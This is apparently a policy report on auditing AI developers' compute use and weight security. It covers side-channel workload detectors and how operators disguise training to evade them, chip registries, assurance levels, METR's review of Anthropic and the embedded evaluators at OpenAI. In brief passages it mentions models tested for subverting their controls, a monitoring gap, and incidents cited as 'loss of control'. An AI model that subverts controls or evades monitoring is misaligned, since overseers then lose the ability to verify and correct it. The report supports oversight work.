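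The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time on runs that weren't in its training data. It has a physical basis, because training includes a backward pass and so takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. Accuracy falls to between 43 and 87 percent when an operator who knows how the classifier works disguises runs in ways that weren't in its training data.

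The classifier wrongly flagged about 3.1 percent of work that wasn't training, which is a problem at scale. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips were serving customers, it would flag roughly 1,800 of them at any moment. Repeated readings would clear some of these chips, but a non-training job with an unusual pattern might trigger a false alarm every time. The classifier also can't tell declared training from undeclared training. Its best use in compute accounting is to check that hours logged as inference were inference.

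The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that protects and signs the readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for evidence that doesn't require trusting the chip or the machine around it.

In their method, a challenger sends the chip tasks at random times and measures how long the answers take, because a chip that is busy with other work tends to answer late. There are four tasks. The first is a search puzzle that occupies many processing units at once, the second is a chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order, and the third is a large matrix multiplication. The fourth tests whether data is in the chip's own memory or somewhere slower.

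The tasks could help check the 7 percent of compute that a developer reports as idle, because an idle chip should complete them at full speed. But they use power and chip time, and they don't reveal what other work a slow chip was doing. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators and don't claim that they are proof.

An auditor can also attach its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models that their classifier hadn't seen. The four ways they tried of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, so even a successful disguise reduces how much training a developer can do in its unexplained hours.

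Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor in a way that fits compute accounting better. He recorded the current during declared inference and idle time and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a classifier what training looks like. The verifier therefore doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

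The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is excellent for one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training with no sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to see the code during each recording and make a new recording whenever the software changed significantly.

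Kimpson's experiments used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and he didn't test an operator who adjusts a disguise to beat the detector. These readings can supplement the verifier's other checks on a log, but they can't yet replace them.

The accuracy the whole system needs depends on its purpose. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a 2026 forum post, examines what it would take to slow training substantially while data centers continue to serve customers. One of its three sufficient conditions is a proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation. That threshold makes sense for slowing training, because a developer left with 5 percent of its compute would train about 20 times more slowly. It isn't enough to rule out a particular run at a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The post's author also knew of no prototype that met any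 of the three conditions.

### Checking the total from outside

Even a perfect log covers only the chips listed in it, so the auditor needs a figure for $N$ that doesn't come from the developer. Cloud providers are the most promising source.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers keep records for regulators. They argue that providers already have most of the necessary information from billing and running their hardware. That information would probably show how much compute a customer's job used and whether the job was large-scale training or inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, it wouldn't show what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

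Comparing invoices with the developer's log would work well for some leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If the providers' invoices add up to 33.6 million GPU-hours and the developer's log covers 31.6 million, the auditor knows that 2 million are missing from the log. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies own, so there may be no independent seller's invoice to compare with the log, and inspectors would have to count the chips instead.

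Financial records offer another check. Six percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 is about $540 million. A company would struggle to pay that much to a secret supplier without its financial auditor noticing. The public can't check this because, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out, Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of its main cloud providers. A compute auditor could ask to see the contracts in confidence, but couldn't use payments to detect misuse of chips that the company has already declared.

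A site's electricity supply limits $N$, because the site can't run more chips than it can power. A meter outside the building can also confirm that a data center has shut down. But metering is a poor way to find a missing 6 percent, because a chip's power draw varies with its job and the cooling load can vary with the weather.

Public estimates of chip sales are even less precise. Epoch AI compiles its totals from companies' comments on their earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports, and uses similar sources to work out who owns the chips. It warns that its figures are no substitute for the industry's private research. It estimates that Anthropic was using "probably still over 1 million" H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and considers usage at Google DeepMind and Meta unclear. Estimates this imprecise could reveal that a developer had declared only half its chips, but not that it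 had left out 5% of them.

Scher and Thiergart propose a chip registry. Manufacturers would register their factories and document every transfer of chips. Inspectors would check serial numbers in data centers and use cameras to make sure no chips left. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to identify. They think inspectors could start counting chips in less than a year if they were given access.

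The registry would have to be very complete. Suppose manufacturers ship five million H100-equivalents in a year and 1 percent of them disappear. Those 50,000 chips could do 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the following year, more than six times the threshold in the US export rule. Such a gap would matter most in an agreement between states, because a single company would find it harder to acquire and run so many missing chips.

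### Rented and overseas compute

A developer can use chips it doesn't own in a country where nobody is auditing it. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the Chinese model Kimi was almost certainly trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He said the chips had been smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand.

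Smuggled chips are missing from their registered location, but chips that a developer rents in Thailand remain at theirs. An inspector who counted the rented chips would find nothing wrong, and the developer's log of its own cluster would also be accurate. The only evidence might be in the Thai provider's records, and only if the provider knew who its customer was.

Developers can also divide a job among several providers so that each sees only a modest amount of work. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could allow one large run to be spread across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Exempting small data centers from inspection would keep costs down, but it would also let developers hide work in them.

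The best remedy is to assign every rented chip-hour to a verified customer and compare all providers' records. A regulator could then add up everything a developer rented, including through subsidiaries. Heim and colleagues note that this works only if many countries take part, since developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight. A US program would have covered foreign customers of American providers, but the executive order behind it was rescinded in January 2025.

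Until such records exist, an auditor can at most conclude that a forbidden run didn't take place on the chips it examined. To assess the whole company, it has to rely on indirect evidence, including payments, staff interviews and whistleblowers. That may be adequate for a listed company under one government's laws, but it would be weak evidence about a rival state, which can pay for compute through channels that no company auditor sees.

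### A test for a given threshold

Whether records can rule out undeclared work depends on the threshold, the size of the fleet and the length of the period. The table below shows the largest share of a fleet's compute that can go unexplained over a year if the records are to rule out a run of a given size. It uses the same effective speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

| Fleet in H100-equivalents | Run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
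|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 79% |
| 1 million | 0.16% | 0.79% | 7.9% |
| 1.7 million | 0.09% | 0.47% | 4.7% |

If 6 percent of compute use were unexplained, the records for the smallest fleet could only just rule out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For a fleet of OpenAI's size, they couldn't rule out even a run ten times as large, unless the developer could also show that the unexplained compute was too scattered to use for one.

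A blind trial would show whether auditors can achieve the required accuracy. An outside group would arrange for a few people at the company to leave some jobs out of the log and mislabel others. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the hidden jobs should occupy about 8,000 of them, since that many would reach the limit in a year. The jobs could be ordinary experiments the company already wanted to run, so the trial needn't waste much compute. Some jobs should run on chips rented abroad under another company's name, and some test periods should contain no hidden jobs, to measure false alarms.

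A system that catches only 90 percent of hidden jobs would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding 29 out of 29. If the auditors missed several, the group could repeat the trial with larger jobs until the auditors found them reliably. If they did so only for jobs using 80,000 chips, the records would support a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and a regulator that wanted a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would need better evidence before relying on the records.

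## What outside access costs, and who should have it

A developer has to let outsiders look at its jobs for a blind trial of its usage log and for most other checks on its records. Each outsider may learn something that a thief or a competitor would pay for. But if the developer keeps outsiders away from everything sensitive, they may see too little to confirm its claims.

### What an auditor has to see

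Suppose a developer claims SL3 security, which should stop a criminal gang. An auditor can test this claim without reading any weights. They need the inventory of copies, the list of accounts that can read each one, the records of who approved recent transfers, and permission to attack the developer's systems. Penetration testers could try to copy a dummy file as large as the model, so that a successful test doesn't put the real weights at risk. For copies in a cloud company's accounts, such as those on Bedrock, the auditor also needs the cloud company's permission, because the developer can't access those accounts itself.

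A compute auditor needs the cloud invoices and the complete scheduler records. For a sample of jobs, the auditor also needs the code, the data, the output and a conversation with the job's owner. Rerunning a job may also require a copy of the model's weights.

The two audits expose different secrets. A report on weight security lists gaps in the developer's defences, which would help a thief until the developer closes them. A log of compute use shows what the developer is researching. Neither auditor needs the other's material, so a developer can limit the damage from one dishonest auditor by using a separate team for each audit.

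### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system, while at the higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole company. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

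These levels cover safety and security claims in general. For weights and compute, they might require the following evidence.

| Level | Claim about weight security | Claim about compute |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The developer's security documents and a test of one system | A summary of the log, in the developer's own categories |
| AAL-2 | The full inventory of copies, access records, and break-in tests on targets the auditor picks | The full log, cloud invoices, and a sample of jobs with their code and owners |
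| AAL-3 | Unannounced tests and inspections, including at cloud companies | Logs the developer committed to in advance, sensor readings, reruns and blind trials |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold even if managers and security staff conspired | An account of nearly all chip time, and independent evidence about chips elsewhere |

A company that says it has no undeclared compute is asking people to believe that it isn't deceiving them. Only an AAL-4 audit could fully confirm that, and nobody can carry one out yet. AAL-2 should catch honest mistakes and clumsy lies, and is probably the most a VCAD report could offer at first.

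Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see compute allocation, along with model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. A developer could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full version. Auditors would also state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain influence if developers adopted the paper's advice.

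### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic is a useful test of what deep access can achieve. For about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR's main finding, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain. It also warned that the index covers tasks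 that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the real improvement.

Outsiders could not have produced this estimate from public information. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up in its documentation for a released model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included Anthropic's unreleased models. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

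Deep access also gave METR some poor evidence. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An auditor who only passed on what employees said would have badly misled the public.

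Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning shortages of compute, data or new ideas that might slow progress. In its published conclusion, METR saw no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But its view had changed during the assessment, so other experts would particularly want to examine this conclusion.

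Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, although it also suits the company's commercial interests.

An earlier review shows how much readers gain from seeing the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed, based on evidence that had appeared since, that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. Readers could follow that argument and disagree with it, whereas in November they mostly had to rely on METR's conclusions and reputation.

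The November review also doesn't show that an outsider can verify a usage log. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied, and it examined how fast the company was progressing, not whether the company's records left out any chips. The review looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

### Evaluators inside the companies

During that 11-week review, Anthropic also gave METR more lasting access under a separate arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

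Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The top tier contains only METR, whose findings Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

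OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length and describes them as much narrower than what Altman had promised.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
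| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, testing whether models try to subvert their controls | To publish what employees tell it, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a test of its monitors | The first phase covers one run |
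| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing the company's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. Disclosure doesn't provide the evidence that limited access misses, but it stops a company from presenting a narrow check as a thorough one.

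Critics object most to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help an assessor find blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who knows about a mislabelled training run is unlikely to report it if the company has to be involved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

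Time and staffing also limit what outsiders can check. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outside researchers had only six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar complaint about Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell isn't neutral, since security firms sell audits, but six people who each examined ten jobs a day would need more than 45 years to get through a log of a million jobs. They could only check a sample, so they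 would need the freedom to choose it.

None of the five assignments in the table is described as an audit of weight security or compute use. The companies have been most open to outside checks on whether their models misbehave. They could add a compute audit to the existing arrangements fairly easily, since the evaluators already have desks, devices and confidentiality agreements.

### Could an inspector steal the weights?

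Inspectors add to the number of people who could steal the weights. Suppose again, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 is a thief. Adding six inspectors to 100 employees then raises the probability of at least one thief from 9.5 to 10.1 percent. If the developer has already cut access to ten employees, the same six inspectors raise it from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. The objection is therefore strongest for the developers with the best security.

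Inspectors can leak model weights only if they can reach them, and most don't need to. They can read logs, interview staff and watch a break-in test from accounts without access to the weight files. When a check requires a rerun, the developer can load the weights onto an isolated machine on its own premises and show the inspector only the result.

The auditor's own systems are a less obvious weak point. In a blog post for the software vendor Waxell, Kelly describes how incidents in a partner's infrastructure led Anthropic to ask outside organisations that test its models to meet security requirements. A small non-profit can't defend a server against a foreign intelligence service, so it shouldn't copy sensitive files to its own systems.

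An inspection can also remove more risk than it adds. For example, METR and Redwood Research discovered a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that a thief might otherwise have found.

### What usage records give away

A job log is a fairly good guide to a company's research. A competitor who saw fifty small experiments in the log, followed by one huge training run, would conclude that one of the experiments had worked, and the dataset names might show which. Anthropic treats details of compute and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

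The worry extends to honest auditors who work for several companies. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other firms. The six METR staff work apart from their colleagues, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

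There are four main ways to limit what gets out.

| Method | What it protects well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Work on site only | Files, because nothing leaves on the auditor's devices | People can still remember an idea, and travel makes audits slow |
| Sealed analysis room | Almost everything, because only a verdict comes out | It answers only questions that both sides agreed on in advance |
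| Aggregate results | Individual projects | Readers can't check the totals |
| Cleared staff | Against spies and careless people | Vetting takes time, and whoever does the vetting can exclude critics |

On-site work is the easiest form of access to start with, and both companies already use it. It suits security audits because the auditor has to follow unexpected leads. But an auditor can still remember an algorithmic insight, even if the company restricts laptops.

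A sealed room like Cankaya's would prevent that, because no person reads the records. It works best for precise questions, such as whether any job used a new model in its first 14 days. It would be poor at detecting when a team's explanation for a job made no sense.

Even aggregate figures can show competitors what a company is doing. Suppose the capabilities share at the invented company with 100 million H100-hours per fortnight rose from 66 to 72 percent between two reports. Competitors would learn that six million extra hours had gone into capabilities research, and might guess that a large run had begun. The auditor could check the figures every fortnight but publish only quarterly averages, which would hide when the increase happened. The public would then learn months late that the company had broken a limit, unless the auditor had to report violations immediately.

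A third party should vet outside staff who work on site at an AI developer. OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out the person most likely to find a problem.

These methods don't solve the problem with METR's November report, because someone other than Anthropic and METR needs to see the redacted evidence. A second group could read the full 100 pages under the same restrictions and publish only whether it agreed. OpenAI has accepted something similar for Transluce, whose unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than showing them to nobody, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

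### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that embarrasses its host may not be invited back. Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. Donations fund METR, which accepts no fee, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing and will decide how much Transluce can see. Goodfire has closer ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

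METR twice criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public and kept its access, which is somewhat reassuring. But this is one friendly relationship rather than a system, and Anthropic could become less tolerant if a finding threatened its share price.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want new ways to pay auditors. For example, every frontier developer could contribute to a common fund, and an independent body would assign each developer an auditor and pay the auditor from that fund. The developer could object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, but couldn't pick a replacement.

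### What a regulator should control

An independent body with that much influence could itself fail. Regulators need people who understand training clusters, and most of those people work for developers or hope to, so the regulator could be captured and approve weak audits. It could also use research records to harass a company that had annoyed the government, or to help one the government preferred.

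The best protection is to give the records and the powers to different organizations. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do the inspections, supervised by a non-profit body like the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve the body's standards. A regulator would then receive findings without holding a copy of the log, and would have to persuade a court before it stopped a training run. This would be slower than letting one agency do everything, so it would need an emergency procedure for a run that looked immediately dangerous.

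More than one government should also be able to act. The federal government has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Overlapping authorities burden companies, but a developer would have to capture all of them to escape scrutiny.

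### Agreements between competitors

A developer can accept an auditor without consulting its competitors, so outside access by itself creates little antitrust risk. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, makes this point about embedded evaluators in an analysis of Amodei's pacing proposal. Antitrust becomes a problem if the companies agree with one another to limit research.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. For other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

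A joint promise to slow the development of new capabilities could count as a restriction of output under antitrust law. Holland & Knight think a safety justification probably wouldn't save the promise if a court saw it only as such a restriction. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company chose its own timetable, would look very different. Exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and Amodei has suggested that some coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

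A statutory limit would avoid most of this, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with each other. Until there is one, each company can set its own limit, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run, and let an auditor confirm that it complied. Auditors also have to avoid passing one company's plans to another, since that could help competitors coordinate even if nobody intended it.

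### If slowing down does no good

Much of the interest in compute records comes from people who want to slow AI research, but slowing it may not be worthwhile. Patients would wait longer for treatments that AI helps to discover. Developers outside an agreement to slow down would catch up, and participants could later make sudden progress by using the chips they had held back. If these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of extra time for safety work, even a very accurate audit would only help to enforce a bad policy.

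The case for weight security doesn't depend on this dispute. Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible still has no reason to want a criminal gang to have the latest model, and can support audits that test whether its weights are secure.

Compute audits can measure research without committing anyone to limiting it. METR's finding is useful to both sides of the debate over a slowdown. If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, supporters will see a growing danger and opponents will see how much progress a slowdown would prevent. Without access to the company's data, both sides would be arguing over numbers that only its employees had seen.

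Opponents can reasonably suspect that measurement will lead to control, because the people who proposed VCAD say they want it as a first step. A law could address that concern by requiring audits now and leaving any cap on research to a separate vote. Legislators would then have a year or two of audited figures before they had to decide.
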